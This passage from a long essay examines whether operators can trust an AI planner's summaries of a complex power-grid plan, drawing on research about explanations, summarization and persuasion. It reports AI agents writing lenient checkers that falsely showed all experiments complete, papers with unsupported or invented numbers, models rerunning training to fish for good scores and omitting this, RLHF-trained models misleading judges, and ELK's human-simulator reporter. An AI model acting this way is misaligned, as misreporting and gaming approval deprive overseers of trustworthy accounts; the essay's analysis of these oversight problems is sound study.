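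The first version of the paper reported highly significant differences between the groups in the larger study. A later version, retitled *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, keeps the figures of 16.2 and 37.5 percent but reports that the differences between groups were not statistically significant (p = .055, just above the usual limit of .05). Each group had only 20 students, and each student saw four wrong answers from the AI, so the two percentages are 13 and 30 successes out of 80. This is suggestive but not conclusive evidence that explanations hid the AI's errors on these puzzles.

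Explanations helped much more on LSAT questions. Another 80 students took part, and the AI was again wrong on four questions out of ten. Students corrected 47.5 percent of its errors when they saw its explanation, compared with 27.5 percent when they saw only its answer. They also agreed with it more often when it was right, 89.2 percent compared with 62.5 percent. Students with explanations accepted at most 52.5 percent of the wrong answers, so the likelihood ratio of their agreement was at least 1.7, higher than for any group in the experiment by Palod and colleagues.

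Fok and Weld's theory fits this contrast. A student can compare an explanation of an LSAT question with the passage line by line, but has to turn an explanation of a visual puzzle back into shapes before checking it. Cohen and colleagues caution that the studies also used different models and explanations, so it's unclear which difference mattered.

Bansal and colleagues also used LSAT questions, but in their study explanations made people worse at catching the AI's errors. The results may differ because of who wrote the explanations. Bansal and colleagues wrote a short logical argument for every wrong option, in the same tone as the arguments for the right ones. In the newer study, the AI wrote the arguments for its own wrong answers, and these may have had visible gaps. If so, how much an explanation reveals depends partly on how well its author can argue for something false.

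Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, found signs that training can make a model's explanations worse at exposing its wrong answers. They measured how well explanations helped readers, mostly AI models, tell right answers from wrong ones. More accurate models' explanations were no better at this, and their wrong answers were often harder to catch. The researchers also followed two small models, Tulu and OLMo, through their training. Readers who saw no explanation accepted some of Tulu's wrong answers to school arithmetic problems. Tulu's explanations exposed 72 percent of such answers before it was trained on preferences between answers, and 60 percent afterwards.

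Rewriting the explanations in simpler language or numbered steps did not reliably help. Readers caught more mathematical errors when the explanation included notes on where other attempts at the same problem differed from it, and more factual errors when a stronger model had checked each claim. Both changes added outside information to the explanation, which the theory predicts would matter more than style. Explanations did not help in a trial with 19 students, who judged 83.6 percent of answers correctly without them and 80.9 percent with them.

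*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared relevant passages with AI-written explanations as aids for people checking an AI's answers about a document. Both made checking more efficient without making it less accurate. But people who saw the explanations relied on the AI more than people who had only the document, and people who saw the passages relied on it less.

The experiment by Palod and colleagues is harder to fit with Fok and Weld's theory. Its participants mostly couldn't verify the answers, yet the full reasoning seems to have helped them somewhat. Fok and Weld would probably reply that verification comes in degrees, and that a high school graduate can check a few lines of algebra without being able to solve the whole problem. That is plausible, but if every improvement counts as proof that people could verify something, no experiment could contradict the theory. The theory is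 safer as a rule of thumb for judging an explanation before anyone relies on it.

The planner's reason for starting with Northside does fairly well by this rule, because the company has its own records of winter demand. Fok and Weld describe a second maze, with three exits, where the question is which exit is nearest. Drawing the path to one exit doesn't answer it, because the reader also needs to see the paths to the other two. Similarly, the operators need the winter demand of all 40 substations, not just Northside's. If Northside doesn't have the lowest demand, the explanation is false, but Northside may still be a sensible place to start for some other reason.

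## What is lost when a hard plan is simplified in good faith?

Starting with Northside is one choice among thousands in the grid plan, and the operators don't have time to ask for an explanation of each. They could instead ask for a two-page summary of all 600 pages. The summary is *faithful* if nothing it leaves out or changes would alter their decision.

Simplifying a plan loses information even when nobody wants to mislead. A planner trained to win approval may slant its summary, but a two-page summary would also lose information if it were written by a retired engineer who understood the entire plan and gained nothing if the company approved it.

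### Missing assumptions

The plan depends on 40 assumptions, and the engineer has room for five sentences about them. She picks the five that seem most important, including the assumption that the main and backup computers won't fail together. She leaves out the assumption, true on almost every day of the year, that repair crews can reach any substation within two hours to work the breakers by hand if the new software fails.

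The plan schedules all three switchover weekends for January, and the operators know that snow closes the road to the Hillcrest substation for several days most winters. If they had read the assumption about repair crews, they would have asked to wait until spring. But the engineer, who doesn't know about the road, left that assumption out of her summary. She would have to know what the operators know to summarize the plan faithfully for them.

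She could also pick the five riskiest assumptions and still leave out most of the risk. Suppose each of those five has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, and each of the other 35 has a 1 percent chance. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one assumption is wrong is 23 percent among the five and 30 percent among the other 35.

Experts disagree about which details a summary can leave out. *OmitEHR* (2026) describes software that looks for omissions in AI-written summaries of hospital stays. Two doctors reviewed the ten omissions it ranked highest for each of 25 summaries. In 24 of the 25, both doctors confirmed at least one omission as medically meaningful. Of the 250 suggested omissions, 71 seemed meaningful to both doctors and another 70 to only one. Some of these omissions might not have changed any patient's treatment, so the summaries weren't necessarily unfaithful.

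Checking a summary for errors may not reveal what is missing. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) prints the instructions for an AI system that checked AI-written medical notes, including an instruction not to flag missing information.

Summaries can also keep a claim but drop its conditions. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten AI models with the original texts. In one of the texts, researchers concluded that two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 summarised this by calling the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. It left out the doses, the 26-week period and the comparison with a placebo.

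Peters and Chin-Yee counted a summary as overgeneralised if it dropped a limit such as "most patients", moved a result from the past tense to the present, or turned a finding into advice. This measure is strict, since changing "was" to "is" often does no harm. When simply asked for a summary, Llama 3.3 overgeneralised 71 of 100 medical abstracts, ChatGPT-4o 48 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 14. Most models overgeneralised more when asked for accuracy. Medical experts who summarised full articles for a journal did not generalise significantly more than the articles did. The odds of a sweeping conclusion were almost five times as high in AI summaries as in the experts'.

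Those models are now old, and newer ones seem to do better on some texts. *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* compared summaries of a medical consensus on knee rehabilitation and found no significant difference between human experts and GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 3.0, although one consensus is a narrow test. In *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal*, models extracting evidence from cancer papers rarely invented anything. They omitted things more often, but most omissions were differences in emphasis or detail.

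### Guesses that sound like facts

The engineer's summary includes three claims: the grid stays stable if measurements arrive 200 milliseconds late, staff can return to the old software within ten minutes, and the spare parts will arrive by December. In the full plan, the first claim has a proof, the second is an estimate that nobody has rehearsed, and the third is a supplier's promise. The summary makes all three sound equally certain, so the operators can't tell that they should spend their time on the second and third.

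Small doubts also add up. Suppose the switchover has ten steps, each with a 95 percent chance of success according to the plan. The engineer writes that each step will work, which is nearly right for any single step. But if the steps are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is about 60 percent. The operators might accept that risk in May but not in January.

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI models change the certainty of a claim when they rewrite it. Five models rewrote sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, and another model compared the certainty of each original and its rewrite. That model's judgments tracked the average of human judgments better than a typical person's did. In one example, a radiologist listed lung disease as one possible explanation for something on a chest X-ray, and the rewrite gave it as the cause.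 When the models paraphrased scientific findings, they changed the certainty of between 38 and 64 percent of them. When they rewrote the findings as newspaper reports, two models changed the certainty 75 percent of the time. Human-written news versions of the same findings changed it 24 percent of the time, though their writers had different goals and more context.

Larger models had the same problem. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 56 percent of the findings it rewrote as news, and GPT-5.4 changed 46 percent. Claude raised certainty more often than it lowered it, but GPT-5.4 lowered it about twice as often as it raised it. Belem and colleagues also tested whole abstracts, which are closer to a plan. The five original models changed the certainty of 15 to 25 percent of the claims, and increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. The researchers have not yet fully validated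 their measure for longer texts.

Summarizing a summary can distort the original further. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased sentences from radiology reports, 20 percent of them became more certain after one round and 40 percent after five. The grid plan could also go through several rounds if the engineer's two pages become a paragraph for the company's board. When models were told to preserve the certainty of scientific findings, increases and decreases became about equally common, but the models still changed the certainty of about 40 percent of the findings.

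Summaries can also confuse a lack of evidence with good news. According to *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering*, GPT-5 sometimes confused evidence that a treatment doesn't work with a lack of evidence either way. In the grid plan, "tests found no faults under winter load" and "no tests covered winter load" could both become "no known faults in winter."

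The newest models can correctly judge that a research question is open but fail to say so clearly. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) tested six leading systems on 40 questions that had been open until newly accepted papers answered them. The systems could not see those papers. When GPT-6 Astra had to answer yes or no, it correctly judged that 98 percent of the questions had not been studied. In ordinary answers, it said this plainly only 8 percent of the time. The systems often called questions open but described earlier papers as having mostly answered them. They were much clearer about questions that researchers had already answered. Across 22 models, the more capable ones judged more accurately but had a larger gap between their judgments and their ordinary answers.

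A grid planner with the same habit might have information that nobody has rehearsed the return to the old software, and still write about the many related tests. Zyskind largely fixed the problem by asking separately for the yes-or-no judgment and a check of each cited paper, then building the answer from these with a fixed template. GPT-6 Astra's share of plain answers rose from 8 to 95 percent. Operators could similarly ask whether anyone has rehearsed the return before asking for an account of the testing.

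Keeping every doubt has drawbacks too. *Individual Uncertainty and the Uncertainty of Science* reports two studies in which lay readers trusted a scientific text less when they noticed that its findings were tentative. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, publishes plain-language summaries for the public. *Conclusiveness, linguistic characteristics and readability of Cochrane plain language summaries* examined 4,360 of them and found that 80 percent had no conclusive message. Such a summary may be honest if the evidence is weak, but the reader still has to decide what to do.

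### Familiar words for unfamiliar ideas

Suppose the planner correctly writes that scheduling substations is *NP-hard*, meaning the general problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP. The engineer's readers don't know the term, so she writes that a schedule is extremely hard to find. That is false for this grid, because a computer can schedule its 40 substations almost instantly. An operator who believes her might not ask for a second schedule that avoids the weekend of a big football match.

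In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026), scientists and engineers from other fields compared research summaries with versions simplified by AI. They preferred the simplified versions for understanding in 73 of 92 judgments. But replacing terms such as "NP-hard" with everyday phrases made the text less precise, and readers who don't know the original term can't easily tell what they have lost.

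Some technical terms are also ordinary words. In control theory, a proof that a power grid is stable may show only that the grid returns to normal after a small disturbance, but most people take "stable" to mean that the power stays on. The sudden loss of a large power station is a large disturbance, so a grid that was correctly proved stable could still black out.

The hardest case is a concept with no ordinary name, such as the planner's groups of grid states. Suppose the new software disconnects the eastern line only when the grid is in one of these groups. Demand is high in nine of the group's ten states, so the engineer writes that the software disconnects the line only when demand is high. The tenth state occurs on windy spring nights, when demand is low. Relying on this description, the operators might schedule repairs to the backup line for a quiet night in April, when the software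 could disconnect the eastern line.

### How a clear summary affects its reader

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argued in *The seductions of clarity* (2021) that people use the feeling of clarity to decide when to stop investigating. Nobody has time to get to the bottom of everything, so people tend to keep thinking while they feel confused and stop once a subject feels clear. This usually works well enough, but a subject can feel clear to someone who doesn't understand it.

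People who understand something can see how its parts fit together, explain new cases and describe it to others. Nguyen argues that a simple system of ideas can make people feel able to do all this even if the ideas are wrong. An operator who has read the engineer's two pages can tell a colleague how the switchover works and why Northside goes first. That explanation makes sense whether or not the road to Hillcrest is open. The awkward details the engineer removed might have made the operators ask more questions.

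Nguyen writes mostly about people who create false clarity on purpose, such as those who promote conspiracy theories, but he thinks it can also arise without bad intentions. He compares this to an excellent pastry shop that makes it harder for him to eat well, though nobody there means him harm. He also gives the example of scores that sum up something complicated, such as a country's quality of life. A statement like "The plan meets all 1,000 requirements" could give operators a similar false sense of clarity. Nguyen presents his account as a plausible hypothesis that needs more evidence.

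Psychologists have tested a related idea, the *easiness effect*. Scharrer, Bromme and colleagues (2012), in *The seduction of easiness*, gave lay readers short arguments for medical claims, either full of technical terms or with familiar words in their place. Readers of the easier versions agreed more with the claims, felt more confident in their own judgment and were less keen to consult an expert.

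Scharrer's team later used real articles in *When science becomes too easy*. Fradera (2017), in *Accessible science reporting can foster overconfidence in readers*, describes how 73 German adults imagined a friend had asked whether a health claim was true. Each read two articles from the popular press and two written for experts. After the popular articles, they agreed more with the claims and were less likely to say they needed an expert. Chemistry World's *Research has opened the debate on science communication in the post-truth era* objected that the sample was small and the effect moderate.

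*Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims* (Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler, 2021) reports a study of 43 students who firmly believed that humans cause climate change. Each student read two easy texts and two difficult ones. One text of each kind supported the student's belief and the other contradicted it. The averages below cover all four texts, on a scale from 1 to 7.

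| After reading | Easy texts | Difficult texts |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the claim | 4.40 | 3.87 |
| Trust in one's own judgment | 3.95 | 3.28 |
| Desire to rely on an expert | 4.28 | 4.63 |

The difference came from texts that supported what the students already believed. Easy wording had no significant effect when a text contradicted their beliefs. The grid operators already expect their plan to work, so a clear summary of it is the kind of text most likely to make them overconfident.

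Warning readers that plain language can make claims seem more credible may not help much. *A new dimension of simplified science communication* (Salzmann, Walther and Kaspar, 2025) reports an experiment in which 179 students watched short animated videos about psychology studies, in either plain or scientific language. Students who saw the plain versions found the studies more credible (5.16 against 4.56 out of 7) and felt better able to evaluate them (3.52 against 3.11), but were not significantly more willing to decide without further information. About half of the students had first watched a video explaining this "easiness effect", which made no significant difference. The paper also mentions experiments in which readers trusted texts more when they looked more scientific, so plain language doesn't always increase trust.

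These experiments measured people's beliefs and confidence, but did not test whether they made worse decisions. Agreeing more with a true claim is not a mistake, but the engineer could write an equally readable summary of a plan with a hidden flaw.

People also overestimate how well they understand familiar things. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood devices such as zips and flush toilets, and then to write out how the devices worked. People's ratings fell after they tried. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the *illusion of explanatory depth*. In a later international survey, reported in *Explaining public understanding of the concepts of climate change, nutrition, poverty*, more than 70 percent of people said they could explain climate change, but only about 41 percent could pick out the accepted definition and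 explanation.

The grid operators could try the same exercise. Each would put the summary away and write down what the new software does in the first second after a fault at Hillcrest. If they got stuck, they would know which pages to ask for.

### When a summary is enough

Without a summary, the operators would read a tenth of the plan and know nothing about the rest. A summary can help them choose which tenth to read. People also make good decisions from summaries every day, including in the company's own control room. Each morning the staff receive an hourly demand forecast that condenses thousands of measurements into 24 numbers. They know that the evening peak matters most, they can look up the data for any district, and by midnight they know how accurate the forecast was.

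The last of these advantages protects the control room staff even if the forecast is misleadingly clear. Nguyen points out that bridge builders learn their theory is wrong when their bridges fall down, whereas many moral and social theories have no such obvious test. He also cites an analysis in which Rolf Reber and Christian Unkelbach found that ease of understanding is a good guide to truth when most of the claims people meet are true. The staff can check a year of past forecasts to see whether most of them were accurate.

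The operators are in a weaker position with the grid plan. They know about the road to Hillcrest, but they don't know which details of the software matter. They can ask for any page in full, but they will only think to ask if something prompts them. The engineer could help by listing all 40 assumptions in a line each, with the confidence level the plan gives for each. At 15 minutes each, the operators could discuss the whole list in ten hours, which they can fit into two weeks.

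A trial at one substation will show within days whether the software runs, but the first storm severe enough to test the whole plan may not come for years. By then the company will already be using the software at all 40 substations.

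## What fails when the author of the plan also writes the summary?

A company with someone like the retired engineer could ask her whether to approve the plan. Most companies will have to get the summary from the planner or from another AI system, and using another system brings its own problems. The planner's two-page summary can leave out everything that the engineer's left out in good faith, and the operators have more reason to wonder what else is missing.

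### Nothing to check the summary against

The operators can check whether the summary is faithful only by comparing it with the plan, but they asked for a summary because they can't fully understand the plan.

Operators can't solve this problem by asking the planner for more. If they request a ten-page version to check the two-page one against, the planner will write that too, and an assumption missing from one may well be missing from both. If they ask whether the summary is faithful, the planner will answer yes whether the summary is faithful, contains a mistake the planner hasn't noticed, or was slanted to win approval. The answer has a likelihood ratio of about 1, so it barely changes the odds that the summary is faithful. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* describes an imaginary model that always gives the answer its user is most likely to believe, and so answers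 yes when the user asks whether it is now completely honest.

The operators can still compare the summary with the tenth of the plan that they understand. If the summary makes 50 claims, they might trace five of them to pages they can follow. If five of the 50 claims are wrong and the errors are scattered at random, there is a 58 percent chance that all five claims the operators check are correct. But the errors may not be random. A planner that has learned which subjects its readers know could be accurate on those subjects and inaccurate elsewhere, and then the claims the operators check would always be correct.

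### A planner that means well

An honest planner can still write an unreliable summary. Suppose it misreads a manual and concludes that measurements never arrive more than 200 milliseconds late, although those from Hillcrest can be 350 milliseconds late. It correctly proves that the grid stays stable with delays of up to 200 milliseconds, and writes in the summary that late measurements will not destabilise the grid. The summary accurately reports the planner's conclusion, so if the operators ask for a second one, they will get the same confident claim, based on the same misreading.

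For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave nine AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) 15 unsolved research problems and asked for a finished paper on each. One agent, Claude Fable 5, planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but its program for launching the experiments included them at only one. The agent then wrote a checker to confirm that every experiment had run. The checker took its list from the launching program, not the original plan, so it reported 41 out of 41 experiments complete when four planned ones were missing. Lee and colleagues inspected 64 runs by hand and found that the agent had checked its own work too leniently in 58 of them.

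An AI judge also examined all 135 papers for integrity, and 114 failed. Of these, 90 didn't match their own code, 85 reported numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 claimed work that the agent had never done. GPT-6 Astra did best, passing on 11 of its 15 papers, but it was also the judge. The failure rate depends a good deal on which model is judging. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 judge 30 of the papers again, and it passed twice as many as GPT-6 Astra had.

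Alfaqeeh and colleagues also labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's own files but came from a different experiment, measurement or run. The grid planner might write that the old breakers at Hillcrest open in 42 milliseconds, when it measured that figure on new breakers at Northside. An operator who searched the planner's files for "42" would find it and might accept the claim. In the study, 87 to 95 percent of the numbers that agents had attached to the wrong result passed a check of whether the number appeared anywhere in the files.

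### Saying what it knows or what people would believe

A planner may also know about a problem and not report it. In *Eliciting latent knowledge* (December 2021), Christiano, Cotra and Xu asked how people could train an AI system to report what it knows when they can't check its answers. Their example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond from thieves.

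An AI system operates the machinery of a vault that holds a diamond. It considers many sequences of actions, predicts what the vault's camera would show after each, and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. Many sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so they judge only the video. A sequence that keeps the diamond safe would get a good rating, but so would one that replaces the diamond with a fake or tampers with the camera. The system must contain information about the tampering, since it could not otherwise predict what the camera would show.

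The developers could therefore add a second component, the *reporter*, which uses the system's internal information to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They would train it on easy cases, where a weaker AI system runs the vault and any tampering is obvious, so people know the right answers. They would hope that it also answers correctly in hard cases.

Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training:

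- The *direct translator* puts what the system believes into human terms. If the system keeps track of what is at every point in space, the translator finds the point where the diamond is, checks whether that point is on the pedestal, and answers.
- The *human simulator* takes only the actions and the predicted video, works out what a person who saw them would conclude, and gives that as the answer.

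In easy cases people reach the right conclusion, so the two reporters give the same answers and get the same scores. They differ when a thief has taken the diamond but a tampered camera still shows it on the pedestal. The direct translator then reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is still there.

Adding hard cases to the training could make things worse, because tampering would also fool the people who supply the training answers. Suppose they answer 1,000 questions and get 20 wrong. The direct translator would match their answers 980 times and the human simulator all 1,000 times, so training would favour the simulator. Removing those 20 questions would make the two reporters tie again, but to find the questions, the developers would need to know when they had been fooled.

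In the grid plan, the planner's simulations might show that the new software will disconnect the eastern line on windy spring nights. If the operators ask about known problems, a planner that works like the direct translator will report the disconnections. One that works like the human simulator will work out what the operators would conclude from the documents they can follow, and answer that there are no known problems. Its answers would fit everything the operators could check, but they would be useless because they would contain nothing the operators couldn't have concluded themselves.

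Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a possible fix, which is to reward reporters whose answers change when the system's internal state changes. This would seem to rule out the human simulator, which uses so little of that state, but a reporter could earn the reward without describing the state. It could treat the state as a random number and use it to pick one of the situations that a person would consider possible.

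Christiano and colleagues were looking for training methods that work even in the worst case. They did not show that real systems become human simulators, and they thought it plausible that a reporter trained on easy questions would stay honest on hard ones, because translating information the system already has may be the most natural way to answer. But the grid operators couldn't tell from the planner's answers whether they had a human simulator or a direct translator. Even a direct translator would repeat the planner's mistake about the 200 milliseconds.

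### What training on approval did to small models

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training for approval makes a model's mistakes harder to catch. In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), developers collect people's judgements of a model's answers, train a second model to predict those judgements, and then train the first model to give answers that the second scores highly.

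The researchers gave a model a reading task and a programming task. In the reading task, it answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer. They recruited 35 people to judge the answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. The judges saw work the model had produced before and after this training, without knowing which was which.

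| Task and what the training rewarded | Wrong judgements, before → after | Wrong work accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading: predicted verdicts of people judging the same task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading: predicted preferences of chatbot users | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming: passing the two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After the models were trained, judges approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of their work, although the models had barely become more accurate. In the first row, the judges then did worse than chance.

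The trained models had become better at defending wrong answers. They invented statistics that judges found convincing, or quoted real sentences from the passage that seemed to support the wrong option. Their incorrect programs became harder to read and often passed every test the judges wrote. Judges spent slightly longer on these programs than on earlier ones and still made more mistakes. When the researchers rewarded correct answers instead, the resulting models misled people far less often.

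This experiment is now mainly of historical interest. The models were tiny by current standards, and the judges had only a few minutes. The programming models also trained on a stand-in for human approval, because the researchers had found that people usually judged a program by trying a few simple tests. Later evidence supports the same conclusion, but less directly. Zhu and colleagues found that one small model's explanations exposed fewer of its errors after it was trained on preferences. Studies of leading models in 2026 have found misleading reports, but they did not compare each model before and after training for approval, so they can't show that this training was the cause.

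### Misleading summaries made of true statements

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes reports of this kind. Epoch AI, a research group, gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and asked them to invent a new way of training AI models. The researchers compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, adjusted for how much it slowed training, and Fable 5's achieved no real improvement.

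The models' write-ups gave a better impression. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, so that random variation would eventually produce a good score. Their transcripts show they recognised this would inflate the results, and Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them. The new methods did little, but both write-ups explained at length how they worked and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Owen and Bye concluded that the write-ups weren't directly untrue but left out that the methods were unhelpful, already known, or both. They could not tell whether the models meant to cheat or were confused.

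A true report that a plan passed a trial can be almost useless as evidence if the planner repeated the trial until the plan passed. In the earlier example, a sound plan passed a weekend trial 90 percent of the time and a flawed one 30 percent, so a pass had a likelihood ratio of 3. Suppose the planner runs an equivalent trial in a simulator until the plan passes, up to ten times, and reports only that it passed. If the runs are independent, a sound plan will almost certainly pass at least once, but so will 97 percent of flawed plans, and the ratio falls to 1.03. The operators' odds that the plan is sound should rise from 4 to 1 to only about 4.1 to 1, but if they think there was a single run, they will raise them to 12 to 1.

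A summary can also report the right evidence and draw the wrong conclusion from it. *Grounded but Misleading* (An, Ng and colleagues, 2026) studied explanations of why a message might be a scam. One message told the reader to update their details immediately because their bank account had been suspended. An accurate explanation described the urgency and the request as common tricks for stealing passwords. A misleading one mentioned the same suspension and request but described them as part of a routine security procedure.

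When 28 people rated explanations that cited this kind of evidence, they gave the accurate ones 4.27 out of 5 for helpfulness and the misleading ones 3.00. Their ratings of how well the explanations used evidence from the message were much closer, at 3.89 and 3.66, and that gap could be due to chance. The participants could read the message themselves, which probably helped them notice a problem. The study was small, and the researchers had told an AI system to write the misleading versions, so it doesn't show how often AI systems write such explanations without being told to. But it suggests that operators shouldn't trust a summary just because it cites real test results.

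### Persuading a perfectly rational reader

More careful readers would catch some of these problems, but a planner could mislead even readers who make no mistakes in reasoning. The economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow showed how in their 2011 paper *Bayesian Persuasion*. Their main example is a prosecutor who chooses how to investigate defendants and must report the results truthfully to a judge. The example also applies to plans, with the same numbers.

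Of every 100 plans, 30 are sound and 70 are flawed. The operators approve a plan if they think it has at least a 50 percent chance of being sound. With no report from the planner, they would reject all 100, since each has only a 30 percent chance. If the planner accurately reported which plans were sound, the operators would approve those 30.

A planner that wants as many approvals as possible can do better with this policy:

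- It recommends all 30 sound plans.
- It also recommends 30 of the 70 flawed plans, chosen at random.
- It reports that the other 40 are flawed.

The operators know the policy. When they see a recommendation, they reason correctly that 30 of the 60 recommended plans are sound, so this one has a 50 percent chance of being sound. That just meets their standard, so they approve it. The planner gets 60 percent of its plans approved, and half of those are unsound.

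The likelihood ratio gives the same answer. The planner recommends every sound plan but only three in seven flawed ones, so a recommendation has a likelihood ratio of 7/3. The operators start with odds of 3 to 7 that a plan is sound, and multiplying by 7/3 gives 1 to 1.

No policy can get more plans past these operators. At least half of the plans they approve must be sound, and only 30 sound plans exist. In general, if a share *p* of plans is sound and the operators require a probability *t* that is higher than *p*, then

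largest share of plans approved = *p* ÷ *t*

These reports are worth nothing to the operators. A 50 percent standard makes sense if approving a flawed plan does as much harm as approving a sound one does good. The harm from the 30 flawed plans then equals the good from the 30 sound ones, so the company would have done just as well by rejecting everything.

Stricter operators approve fewer flawed plans. If they require 90 percent confidence, the planner can get only about 33 plans approved, of which 3 are flawed. The grid operators expect four plans in five to be sound, so if they required only 50 percent confidence, they would approve every plan without a report. If they required 90 percent, the planner could still get 89 plans in 100 approved, including 9 of the 20 flawed ones.

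The planner wouldn't have to say anything false. It could design a simulated winter that every sound plan survives and that three in seven flawed plans also survive, perhaps by leaving out ice storms, and then report which plans survived. The operators could know exactly what the simulation covers and still approve 30 flawed plans.

The calculation assumes that the planner sticks to its policy and that the operators know what the policy is. A planner that could depart from its policy would have an incentive to recommend every plan. If the operators expected that, they would learn nothing from its recommendations and would reject all 100 plans. An AI system's training may fix its behaviour well enough to count as a policy, but operators who have seldom seen its flawed plans can only guess what the policy is, and they may guess badly. If they wrongly believe that the planner recommends only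 sound plans, it can recommend all 100 and they will approve 70 flawed ones.

### Assuming the worst about silence

Operators who suspect that a planner is leaving out bad news can treat every omission as bad news. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that buyers who do this can force a seller to reveal everything.

Suppose the grid plan relies on backup batteries that last a whole number of hours from one to ten, each equally likely. The planner has a test certificate with the true figure, which it can show or withhold but can't alter. The operators prefer longer-lasting batteries.

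If the operators assumed that silence meant an average battery life of 5.5 hours, a planner whose batteries last six hours or more would show the certificate to avoid looking worse than it is. Silence would then mean one to five hours, with an average of three, so a planner with four or five hours would show it too. That would leave one to three hours, with an average of two, so a planner with three hours would also show it. With only one and two hours left, a planner with two would show it as well. Only a planner with one-hour batteries has no reason to show it, so the operators can correctly assume that silence means one hour.

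This is consistent with Kamenica and Gentzkow's result, because the planner in the persuasion example decides what evidence will exist, while in the battery example the evidence already exists and the operators know that it does.

The argument also needs statements that the operators can verify. If the planner can write "ten hours" in its summary without proof, it has no need to keep quiet, and the operators learn nothing from what it writes. Most of the plan's claims have no certificate to verify them. For example, a planner can promise that the software will cope with unusual faults just as easily whether or not it is true.

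The operators must also know which facts the planner could have disclosed. They know that batteries run down, so they notice when the summary doesn't mention battery life. But they don't know about the planner's unnamed groups of grid states, so they won't notice that the summary leaves out the one that occurs on windy spring nights. Similarly, Sol's write-up gave a good score but left out the repeated runs. Readers would have to know about this trick to ask how many runs there were and assume the worst if they got no answer.

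Silence is also harder to interpret if the planner might not know the answer. The economist Ronald Dye analysed this problem in 1985. If there is an even chance that nobody has tested the batteries, a planner that knows they last four hours or less does best to keep quiet, because the operators can't tell it from a planner with no test result. If it says nothing, they would rationally expect the batteries to last about 4.6 hours. The planner can therefore hide a bad result, so the operators would do better to insist on a test.

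People may also not be sceptical enough. In laboratory games, the economists Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin found that players often failed to assume that withheld information was bad, and that players with bad information took advantage of this by not disclosing it.

Operators could also be too suspicious. A two-page summary omits almost everything in a 600-page plan, so if the operators assumed the worst about each omission, they would reject every plan, sound or not. The disclosure argument works better when the planner must answer a short list of questions with evidence: how many times it ran each simulation, which tests failed, and which assumptions nobody has checked. The operators can then treat a missing answer as bad news without assuming the worst about everything else the summary omits.

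### What the operators can still use

A summary from the planner is still useful as a record of the planner's claims. If one claim is that staff can return to the old software within ten minutes, the operators can time a rehearsal. They can find out whether the claim is true without knowing whether the summary faithfully represents the full plan.

The claim has to be specific enough that a test could show it is wrong. A rehearsal that takes 25 minutes contradicts "within ten minutes", but hardly any result could contradict "quickly and safely". The operators can ask for numbers, the conditions under which they hold, and the source file for each number. They can also keep a dated copy of the summary, so that they would notice if the planner changed "all substations" to "most substations" after a bad trial.

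Naming the source makes some claims easier to check. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that searches an agent's result files for each number in a paper and tests whether the words around it match the result that the paper describes. The program certified 85 of the numbers that people had also checked, and people agreed that 78 of these came from the right source. It could certify only about a quarter of all the numbers, and most of the rest also had a proper source. An uncertified number is therefore worth asking about, but it isn't necessarily false. A certified number can still come from a badly designed experiment.

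Testing claims may help less than the operators expect if the planner anticipates the tests. In the persuasion example, the planner recommended 30 sound plans and 30 flawed ones. Suppose the operators test a claim from each recommended plan, and the tests catch half of the flawed plans and none of the sound ones. If the planner kept to its old policy, the operators would approve 45 plans, two-thirds of them sound. But if it anticipated the tests, it could recommend 60 flawed plans instead of 30. Half of those would fail the tests, and the operators would again approve 30 sound plans and 30 flawed ones.

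Under these assumptions, testing alone helps only if it catches more than four in seven flawed plans. Otherwise, the operators must also penalize the planner for a failed test. If testing catches half of the flawed plans, the planner loses on average by recommending one when getting caught means losing more than one future approval. The operators could impose this penalty by recording failed claims and holding the planner's next plans to a higher standard.

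## Can a plan be verified without being understood?

A planner that predicts the operators' checks can sometimes write a flawed plan that passes them. Some checks stay reliable even when the planner predicts them, and operators can use them without understanding the plan. The strongest is a *proof checker*, a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof.

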